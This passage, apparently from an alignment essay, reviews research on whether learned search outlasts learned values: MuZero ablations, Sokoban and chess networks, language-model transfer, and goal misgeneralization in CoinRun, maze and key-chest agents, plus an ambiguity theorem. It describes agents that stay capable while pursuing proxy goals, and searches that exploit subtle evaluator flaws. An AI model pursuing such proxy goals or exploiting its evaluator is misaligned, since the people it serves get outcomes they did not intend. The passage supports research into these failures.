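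Razin and colleagues cast doubt on part of this account. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model with its own scoring layer is more accurate than one that takes its scores from a policy's probabilities, and they think this is because the second kind has to learn something harder. But the model that checked round trips took its scores from a policy's probabilities, and it learned to check without learning to solve. Razin and colleagues think that such models do worse because they rely too much on exact wording. In a test where the right answer was to agree with a statement, these models were about 2% accurate when the answers were paraphrased, while models with a scoring layer were 100% accurate. This could also explain the result with word overlap, where only exact wording counts. So some of the benefit of a separate reward model may come from how it produces its score, and that part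 would be little evidence about whether judging is easier than acting.

Even if Swamy and colleagues are right, they compared an evaluator with a policy, not with a search. In a new maze, a memorized list of directions is useless, but the goal of reaching the exit and a general method for finding routes both still apply. The result therefore supports Millidge against someone who expects learned habits to generalize further than learned judgement. It is much weaker against Soares and Yudkowsky, who expect general methods of planning to generalize further. Swamy and colleagues also cite overoptimization, the fall in true quality when training pushes too hard on a reward model, as a sign that neither policies nor reward models generalize all that well out of distribution.

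### Do trained models judge better than they generate?

For simple facts, judging carries further than searching. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open language models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models could confirm that the drug was the cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to name the drug collapsed, while their ability to confirm it declined more slowly and levelled off higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

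The same experiment exposed a weakness in checking. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models gave the new answer but kept confirming the old one. The new data contained nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong. If value judgements behave like this, a developer who corrects a model's idea of what people want could end up with an evaluator that approves of both versions. Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts from computational problems like the round trip and from aesthetic judgements, where people recognize great prose that they could never write. Judging whether an outcome is good is often closest to aesthetic judgement, which has no agreed test.

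Some evidence seems to point the other way. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand that work markedly better. The paper compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. The models also often made mistakes when answering questions about text they had just written.

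This doesn't directly contradict Millidge, because it compares models with people. A model can judge worse than a person and still judge better than it generates. In the image tests, the models that picked the right picture were more accurate than the model that drew the pictures. The language models tested are also several generations old.

One result from *The Generative AI Paradox* is more troubling for Millidge's case. GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, whereas people stayed accurate. A search for the highest score will tend to find subtly wrong options, because a flaw that the evaluator misses does not lower the score. Millidge accepts that a reward model may fail on such inputs if a much more powerful policy optimizes against it without restraint. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary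 cases is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the options a search finds.

Judging also seems to depend on some of the same knowledge as doing the task. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models that answered questions better were also better at judging other models' answers, and they judged best on the questions they could answer themselves. This may partly be because some questions are easier both to answer and to judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares cases where a model could improve a flawed response alone with cases where it needed feedback from a user. When choosing between responses written with and without the feedback, the model preferred the better one 87.7% of the time in the first group and 72.2% in the second. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could recognize some improvements it couldn't make alone, but less reliably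 than those it could.

### Does alignment need only a pointer?

A system's knowledge of values has no effect until something acts on it. Some critics of the search argument think getting the system to act on that knowledge is a small step. They argue that competence requires an enormous amount of knowledge, but a system that has it needs only a *pointer* to be aligned, meaning something that directs it toward a concept it already has, such as "what these users want". For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost thousands. On this view, the pointer also improves without further work, because the concept it refers to becomes more accurate as the model learns.

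A pointer can be learned with little training and still pick out the wrong concept. Like the delivery and the beep in the robot example, "what these users want" and "what the raters will approve" coincide in almost every training example. Fine-tuning for summaries shows that a little training can change what a model does, but it doesn't show which concept the model will follow when the two differ.

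Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggests a way to make the pointer explicit. GPT-4 can judge which outcomes are good about as well as an average person can, and it states its judgments in words people can check. Developers could therefore have a later model of this kind score outcomes and give those scores to a planner. Millidge likewise considers it trivial to aim a planner with an explicit world model at a chosen value function, but does not yet fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts largely from learned habit. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, only that it can supply a usable description of them. Critics add that this description is an approximation, which a strong search could exploit.

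Opponents of the search argument also give reasons for optimism that don't depend on judgement generalizing well. Supervisors can inspect a model's internals, test it in simulated situations and use other models to help them. An AI that only designs chips may never need broad goals. Companies will push hard on every profitable skill, so abilities may improve smoothly enough for developers to test each safety method on slightly weaker systems first. And because perfect planning would take too much computation, real systems may rely on shortcuts that don't divide neatly into a search and a goal. If so, the question of which generalizes further may have no clear answer for some systems.

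### Which kind of evaluator does the case support?

The case that judging carries further than searching is strongest for knowledge of what people value. The small scoring layers, the abundance of writing about values and GPT-4's answers to ethical questions are all evidence about whether a model can identify what people would approve of. The results on checking facts and puzzles support the same conclusion by analogy, as long as the outcome is plainly visible.

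The argument that judging carries further than searching largely fails for progress estimates. Swamy and colleagues point out that an estimate of how much reward each next step will lead to contains the same information as a policy, because the best step is the one with the highest estimate. In the maze, someone who knows the distance to the exit from every cell also knows which way to turn in every cell, so learning to judge progress is as hard as learning to act.

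The advantage that Swamy and colleagues found does concern a success criterion, because a reward model defines success for the training process that uses it. But that criterion is outside the policy, which may come to pursue something else. A cautious evaluator can also serve as a success criterion, but only where a planner chooses by its scores. Children's wants are success criteria from the start, so they are weak evidence about whether a system can acquire someone else's. Of these claims, only the one about pointers explains how knowledge of values could become a trained system's own goal, and the evidence for it so far is mainly that fine-tuning takes few resources.

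## Does learned search skill carry over to new problems?

Researchers can test part of the claim directly by switching a planner's search on and off without changing anything it has learned. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero, whose hand-written tree search relies on a learned world model, policy and value estimate. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, 9x9 Go and the control of simulated bodies.

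### What search adds to MuZero

MuZero uses search in three places. During training, the search produces better moves for the policy to imitate, and it chooses the moves from which MuZero gathers experience. After training, it chooses the moves MuZero plays when it is tested. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that searched in only some of these places, and scored them on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero.

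| Where the program searches | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, apart from looking one step ahead when learning | 46.7% |
| Only to produce moves for the policy to imitate | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and also at test time | 100% |

By the end of training, the network could play almost as well without searching. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results in Go and Sokoban. At test time, raising the number of search passes to 625 per move, from 50 or fewer in most tasks, left the median score 4.7 percentage points below its usual level. Only Go and Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that must swing upright, gained a lot from searching at test time.

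Those tests used familiar situations, where habit works well. Search should matter more where habit fails, so Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and then tested them on mazes of a different type. With the learned world model, search helped very slightly up to 125 passes per move, and scores dropped sharply beyond that. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no prediction errors, made search more helpful, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they began to fall at 3,125 passes.

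### Why more search can make play worse

With a perfect simulator, the remaining errors must come from the policy or the value estimate. To separate the two, Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn whether or not the policy recommends it. Sokoban has five actions, so after five passes the program has scored each one once, and it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Even with the perfect simulator, the program played far worse this way than when it followed its policy without search.

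Their explanation is that MuZero rarely takes actions its policy rates poorly, so it gets little training in valuing the states they lead to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy's top action is worth 0.8 and the program values it correctly. The four other actions are worth 0.3 each, but each has an independent one-in-five chance of being valued above 0.8. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the top action is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Each additional unfamiliar state the search evaluates is another chance of an overestimate. MuZero's usual tree search avoids most of these errors by focusing on actions the policy favours, which are also the ones it has been trained to value.

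Looking further ahead only slowly reduces the effect of errors in the value estimate. The score of a k-step plan includes the value estimate at its end, weighted by γᵏ, where γ is the discount. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the weight after five steps is about 0.985, so a 10-point error in the estimate still changes the plan's score by about 9.85 points. The search would have to look about 231 steps ahead to halve that effect, unless it reached the end of the game first.

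MuZero's learned world model has a similar weakness. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, removed the value network, scored states by playing on at random inside the world model, and let the search try all actions equally. In Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, this search did much worse than the same search with the true simulator. In Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, it failed completely. The world model's errors grew as the actions became less like MuZero's usual choices. In two of the three games, world models from early in training also badly mispredicted how well the better policies that MuZero learned later would do. A deeper search of such a model would not find those policies, because the model does not predict that they do well.

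Robot controllers both underestimate and overestimate values, which can cause a search to miss good plans or pursue bad ones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used a controller trained without planning to estimate the value of a much stronger policy's behaviour. The estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every run. A version trained with a planner made smaller errors, apparently because the planner had tried a wider range of actions. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) describes persistent overestimation in this family of controllers. The planner collects the training data, but the value function evaluates a different, learned policy, so some of its errors never show up in the data.

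Given these results, the claim that search generalizes further than evaluators can hold only for the success criterion, not for progress estimates. A search with bounded lookahead can correct modest errors in its progress estimates, as the Minipacman agents did with a perfect simulator, but it still needs those estimates. Where they fail, the search soon stops finding effective plans, which is a capability failure. In a new city, the delivery robot that values the beep of the customer's scanner gets lost if it can no longer tell which streets bring it closer to a beep, and it can pursue beeps competently only if it still can.

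The danger that the claim describes requires search that finds good plans on new problems. MuZero's search did not do this, although one could argue that the search procedure itself carried over and only the knowledge it relied on failed.

A search also depends less on learned estimates when it can reach a real outcome, such as a finished game or a proof that software can check. It may still need them to decide where to look, because most hard problems have too many possibilities to try them all. Hamrick and colleagues point out that if the policy and value estimate do work in a new setting, it isn't clear that the agent needs to search at all.

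### Can a world model extend the progress estimates?

An agent can first learn how the world works and then calculate its progress estimates, or values, from that, instead of learning them directly from experience. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn more from the same data this way.

Their theorem covers worlds where each action has a definite result, each episode ends, and the reward function is fixed. A learner starts with a set of possible worlds, and each world implies its own correct values. After seeing some data D, the learner can discard every world that contradicts D and keep the values implied by the rest. Call these H_M(D). Alternatively, it can skip the worlds and keep every candidate set of values that is consistent with each observed step, meaning that the value of an action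 equals its reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. Call these H_B(D). The theorem states that

H_M(D) ⊆ H_B(D),

so reasoning through possible worlds never leaves more candidates and sometimes leaves fewer. The advantage disappears if any action in any state could lead anywhere, because then what happens in one place reveals nothing about another.

Young and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of nine cells. Their training data included every possible move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the correct route in certain mazes with two walls. The learner that estimated values directly made errors in the two-wall mazes. In one cell, the correct move was to the right, which had been worse than moving up in every one-wall maze. The other learner used a world model, a plain neural network that had learned how walls block movement, to simulate the moves missing from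 the data, and it learned the correct values. When the data covered only one cell of each two-wall maze, a learner that simulated ten steps at a time still succeeded, but one that simulated single steps failed.

This matters for the argument about values because a system that learns how a new domain works could extend its own competence by practising there in imagination and acquiring progress estimates it didn't have before. The practice still needs a standard of success, and nothing in the process corrects that standard, since the theorem takes the reward function as given.

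Larger experiments support a milder version of this. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 computer games and tested them on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a version of MuZero with no world model or search scored 0.36. Learning a world model without searching it raised the score to 0.45, and full MuZero reached 0.50, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning to predict. When MuZero also had to predict its own future internal states, the score rose to 0.64, a larger gain than the one from adding search. This partly revises the finding of Hamrick and colleagues, since planning does help on new levels of a familiar game, although a better world model helps more.

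World models can also lead a planner to imagine things that can't happen. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that most planners that set themselves imagined intermediate targets will pursue targets they can't reach. Adding a learned evaluator that rejects infeasible targets improved several kinds of planning agent, so here too search improved because of better judgement about what is achievable.

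### Searches that form inside networks

MuZero's search is hand-written, so its experiments can't show how far a *learned* search procedure carries over to new problems. A better test comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, in which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban from reward alone, with no built-in planner or world model. The training levels had four boxes on a 10-by-10 board, and the main network solved 99% of new levels of that kind. With seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller network and 34% for an earlier agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves.

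Guez and colleagues also gave the networks up to ten extra steps to think before the first move. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, which suggests that the networks work out a plan on the spot instead of recalling one. The best network solved 80% of the hardest levels without tree search, but a hand-written tree search guided by a small trained network solved 94%. The tree search took 10 hours, and the best network took less than 48 minutes.

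*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how a network of this type plans. Part of its internal activity is arranged like the game board, with separate layers for each direction. A high value on one square of a "right" layer means the network plans to push a box right from there. The plan starts as short segments beside the boxes and targets, and the network's weights lengthen each segment square by square. If a segment hits a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the segment, erasing it so that another route can form. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored contents of 37 of these planning layers lowered the share of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for wiping 37 layers that don't hold plans.

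Rules such as "extend the path by one square" and "retreat from walls" should work on a board of any size. But training had made the weights strong enough only for 10-by-10 boards, so the plan faded on the 40-by-40 level. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to fix this by multiplying certain weights by 1.2, which also let the network solve a zigzag level 25 squares wide, when it had previously managed only 15. Larger multipliers could make the plan get stuck on a wrong route while the surrounding activity became chaotic. A learned procedure can therefore be general in form and still have a range set by its training.

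The network also learned to select routes by a slightly different criterion from its reward. Every step reduced the reward, so shorter routes were better, but the strength of a route inside the network did not depend on its length. The network took whichever route connected first, which was normally the shortest because all routes grow at the same speed. When the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, each two squares from completion, the network chose the one with 13 steps over the one with 7. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it is a small example of a working search that selects for something other than what the reward favoured.

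Networks that solve mazes by repeating the same computation also generalize unevenly. After training on small mazes, they can solve much larger ones if they run for more steps, but they can fail on mazes that differ in other ways, such as by containing loops.

### What chess networks do with their lookahead

The evidence for search inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, is less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that its network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. They did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which would make the lookahead a search. Cruz (2025) found evidence in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves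 ahead. How much it does so varies greatly between positions.

Even when the lookahead succeeds, the network's final output may not reflect it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but the final output was a different move, even though the lookahead was working normally. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the choice toward safer play. Steering the network away from safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

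Leela's network also estimates the value of each position. In 97% of these puzzles, it valued the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move it chose. Its lookahead and its value estimates were both right, but learned habit overrode them. This failure doesn't fit either view well, though it somewhat favours learned judgement, because comparing the two positions by value would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. The full Leela program does use its values in a tree search.

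Those puzzles come from ordinary chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a network on positions unlike any in its training data. They trained it to imitate the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, after removing every position in which a player had, for example, three queens or two bishops on the same colour of square. The network does no explicit search, and nothing forces it to choose a legal move. The table shows how often its moves were legal and how often they matched Stockfish's first choice.

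| Type of position | Legal | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles like those in training | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

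The network's ability to make legal moves carried over better than its ability to choose good ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an opening position has many reasonable moves and missing Stockfish's first choice is often not a mistake. The comparison is fair on the puzzles, which have only one good answer, and there the network lost only 2.8 points. On the boards full of knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. If this pattern is typical, a trained system in a very strange situation may still choose allowed actions but fail to choose useful ones.

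### When the goal itself is new

Changing the goal is a different test from changing the board. In Horde, a chess variant, White has no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because its rules include only checkmate as a way to win, so Mészáros and colleagues used a version that supports other rules.

Anand and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to measure how much of a trained agent's skill carries over when its goal changes. When only the goal's position changed, both MuZero, which plans, and an agent that did not plan performed almost perfectly. Entirely new tasks, such as pushing an object after learning to pick one up, were much harder. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones. The agent that did not plan fell from 85.2% to 6.8%. The gap remained after training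 on 45 tasks, when MuZero succeeded in 77.2% of attempts at the old tasks and 17.7% of attempts at new ones. Planning helped in each comparison, but most of the skill did not carry over to new tasks.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores. The world model had learned mostly from situations in the training tasks, and it may have emphasized details that matter only there. An agent facing a new task also has to discover what earns reward. A robot that doesn't know it should close the drawer will fail however well it plans, so the scores don't measure search alone. After further practice on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% when it had first trained on ten tasks and 76.7% when it had first trained on 45. With 45 training tasks, the agent without planning did slightly better, at 78.1%.

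Giving the agent its goal as an input removes that ambiguity. DeepMind did this in XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates terrain, objects and goals for a vast number of small games. Agents trained on many of these games could make progress on games kept out of training, without extra practice. A later DeepMind agent, AdA, could also improve over a few attempts at an unfamiliar task by experimenting and remembering the results. These agents support the premise that the same skill can serve many goals. They are weaker evidence that skill generalizes further than values, because the designers stated each new goal in a form the agents had trained on, so the agents' understanding of goals carried over along with their skill.

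### Transfer between domains in language models

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks such as spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of which involved software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also gained 17.5 points on office tasks held out of training, and 9.6 and 3.5 points on two other tests of tool use.

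Of the 731 software tasks, the trained model solved 77 that the original had failed. Its total rose by only about 42, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

Ritchie and colleagues found that after training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It reread less of what it had already seen, and its fixes added about 112 lines of code on average, down from 416. In one task that required replacing some functions in a program, the original model checked that the new functions existed, while the trained model also searched for code that still called the old ones and updated it.

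More frequent testing may avoid the limit that constrained MuZero. A model that runs a test learns whether its plan is working, so it has less need to rely on its own estimate. The habit of checking can carry over to any domain where a check exists, even if the model's judgement of unfinished work does not.

The cause of the gain is unclear. The experiment used one model and one training run, with no comparison model trained on software for the same amount of time. Before practising on its own, the model also learned to imitate 3,000 attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so it may have copied some of Kimi's better habits. General persistence could also explain part of the gain. The work comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in finding that such data is widely useful.

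Transfer can also fail between much more similar tasks. Mészáros and colleagues cite 2025 work by Malek and colleagues, who found that leading models often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did very well on. This suggests that those models had memorized strategies and couldn't adapt them to the easier versions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason not to judge transfer by how similar two tasks look to a person.

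## Do trained agents keep their skill while pursuing the wrong goal?

If search generalizes further than values, some systems should stay competent in new situations while pursuing a goal their designers did not want. Researchers have built small agents that appear to do this. They trained each agent in an environment where two goals required the same actions, then tested it in one where the goals required different actions.

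### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known examples come from Langosco and colleagues' work, first posted in 2021. Their CoinRun agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing one route. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They ran similar tests in three maze games.

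| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Cheese maze | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Line maze | The goal is a yellow line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 tests |
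| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key made sense. In the test, half of the keys were useless, and the agent still made detours to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

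The line maze is a different case because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

A little variety in training largely fixed the agent's behavior in CoinRun. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and agents with memory. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue it wherever it was. The cheese maze required more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. In both games, the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

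### Which part of the agent holds the wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent has a policy, called the *actor*, and a value function, called the *critic*, which share the layers that process the image. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves to reinforce. After training, the actor chooses every move without the critic.

Langosco and colleagues checked whether the actor and the critic had learned the same objective. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. The researchers then altered the game so that the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so an actor that shared the critic's objective would have stopped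 there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right through it.

The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its critic assigned high value to reaching the wall, and its actor moved right. These objectives never conflicted in training, because each level ended at the coin. The goal the agent pursued in the test was therefore a habit of heading right that was built into its policy, not stored in its critic. Correcting the critic after training would have changed the agent's behaviour only if the actor then trained on the corrected estimates. With an added search that scored imagined positions using this critic, the agent would probably have gone to the wall and stayed there, instead of seeking the coin or simply heading right.

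A policy may contain several goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that looks for cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that track the cheese's location and could steer the agent by changing a single activation. In their account, the network pursues several goals depending on the context and represents them redundantly. In such a network, what looks like a goal failing to generalize may be only a shift in the balance between several tendencies.

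### Failures without a moved coin

In the CoinRun test, the experimenters created the new situation, but in one example from Shah and colleagues, the agent creates it by succeeding. The agent moves around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

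One agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then played games of 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. Its behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing only shields. Training on games of 100 steps was enough to prevent the problem.

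Their language model example uses Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Every expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns sensibly. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. After the user replied that it was 6, Gopher correctly answered 8.

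Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because Gopher could have done what the user wanted after a little tuning, such as better examples in the prompt. They define a goal as any task that the untuned behaviour performs well, so "ask at least one question, then answer" qualifies. We could just as accurately say that Gopher copied the pattern of its examples, all of which contained questions. The definition fits both descriptions, so it cannot show that Gopher has anything like an internal goal.

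### How can training fit two goals equally well?

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight by weighting its cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the one with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three.

In one past booking, Alice chose a non-stop night flight that cost 7 units over a night flight with one stop for 4 and a daytime flight with one stop for 8. Under her weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13. Suppose the assistant instead learns weights of 1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and 2 for a night flight, as though Alice enjoyed paying more and flying at night. It scores the flights 9, 1 and 3, so it picks the same one. It also matches her other recorded booking. But if the options are a non-stop daytime flight for 4 and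 a non-stop night flight for 9, the assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight. Alice would score them −4 and −12.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the general condition. Let U be the objective used in training, Ũ some other objective, and S the set of conditions under which training takes place. Training is ambiguous between the two objectives if

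argmax_π E_σ[U] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ] for every σ in S,

which means that, in every training condition σ, exactly the same policies π do best on both objectives. Suppose also that pursuing Ũ would go badly by the standard of U in some condition outside S. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method which is indifferent between equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues Ũ in the new conditions. The reasoning is short. An agent with the wrong objective gets a perfect score in training, so the score gives no reason to reject it.

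Better feedback does not remove the ambiguity. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit the labels perfectly. The two goals lead to different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Real training favours some agents over others that score equally well. This bias could favour the intended goal, although Langosco and colleagues expect it will often favour a substitute that relies on simpler features or comes up more often. The theorem also covers only methods that select agents by their behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could choose between two agents by looking inside them.

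The ambiguity does not by itself make search generalize further than evaluators, because training data can also fit two skills equally well, one of which fails in a new setting. The theorem concerns agents that remain capable outside training, so it assumes that skill carries over.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the true one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers training in which a small share α of the levels distinguishes the true goal from a substitute. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops within ε of the best score. It can then produce an agent that pursues the substitute whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if 1% of levels distinguish the goals and training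 stops within 2% of the best score, an agent can fail on every one of those levels and still score high enough for training to stop.

To counter goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the level designer keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows the cheese. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its score is also within ε of the best policy's on any mixture of those levels. In their experiments, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on random levels did, but they sometimes still failed.

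The guarantee depends on building the revealing levels and rewarding the agent correctly in them. Both are easy in mazes. For a system that acts in the wider world, a person or a language model that judges the agent's behaviour has to supply the correct reward in strange situations.

### Can training history predict the goal?

When several goals fit the training data, the tendencies of the network and its training decide which one it learns. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured those tendencies in 108 agents. Each agent saw a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. All the agents trained on one object first, and 96 of them then had a second stage of training. The test mazes contained two objects. Four colours and six shapes, some of them absent from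 training, made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair 100 times.

These agents had never had to choose between objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability

σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ again converts a number into a probability. This assumption rules out circular preferences, such as choosing crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That average covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze, and it leaves out near-ties.

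The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, though a network that reacts more strongly to some shapes than to others would produce the same pattern. The agents also typically did not pursue most of the objects. When an agent lets the time run out, we can't tell from the scores whether it didn't want the objects or didn't know how to respond to them.

Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond favoured colour over shape, as did the agent in Langosco and colleagues' line maze. The general bias toward shape is therefore a poor predictor of what any one agent will pursue.

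Early goals often survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. An early goal could also interfere with learning a new one. When both stages used a red object, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it would have without the first stage.

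To predict these effects, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much it affects the others. The simulated agent goes for a lone object with probability σ(v). The method then imitates training by repeatedly adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal. A term that discourages certainty stops the process when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is the strength of that term. The same S and τ serve for every agent, so the only thing that varies is the training history.

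With the fitted numbers, and with all values starting at zero for simplicity, training on a red cross raises its value to about 1.43, a blue cross's to 0.90 and a red ring's to only 0.35, which reproduces the bias toward shape. A second stage of training starts from the values the first one left and changes them only as far as the new goal requires, so old preferences persist. For example, after training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth about 0.60. Training on the red cross next therefore adds less value than it would starting from zero, so the cross shape gains less.

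The method correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well, at 87.1%. When the researchers fitted S and τ only to agents with one stage of training, the error in predicting the choices of agents with two stages was about half that of assuming every outcome was equally likely.

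These results come from one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single run per agent. The method also needs a list of the features an agent might pursue, which is easy to write for coloured shapes and much harder for a model trained on human approval. If early goals also persist in larger systems, good values learned early might survive later training for skill, but accidental ones might too.

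### Did search carry over while the evaluator failed?

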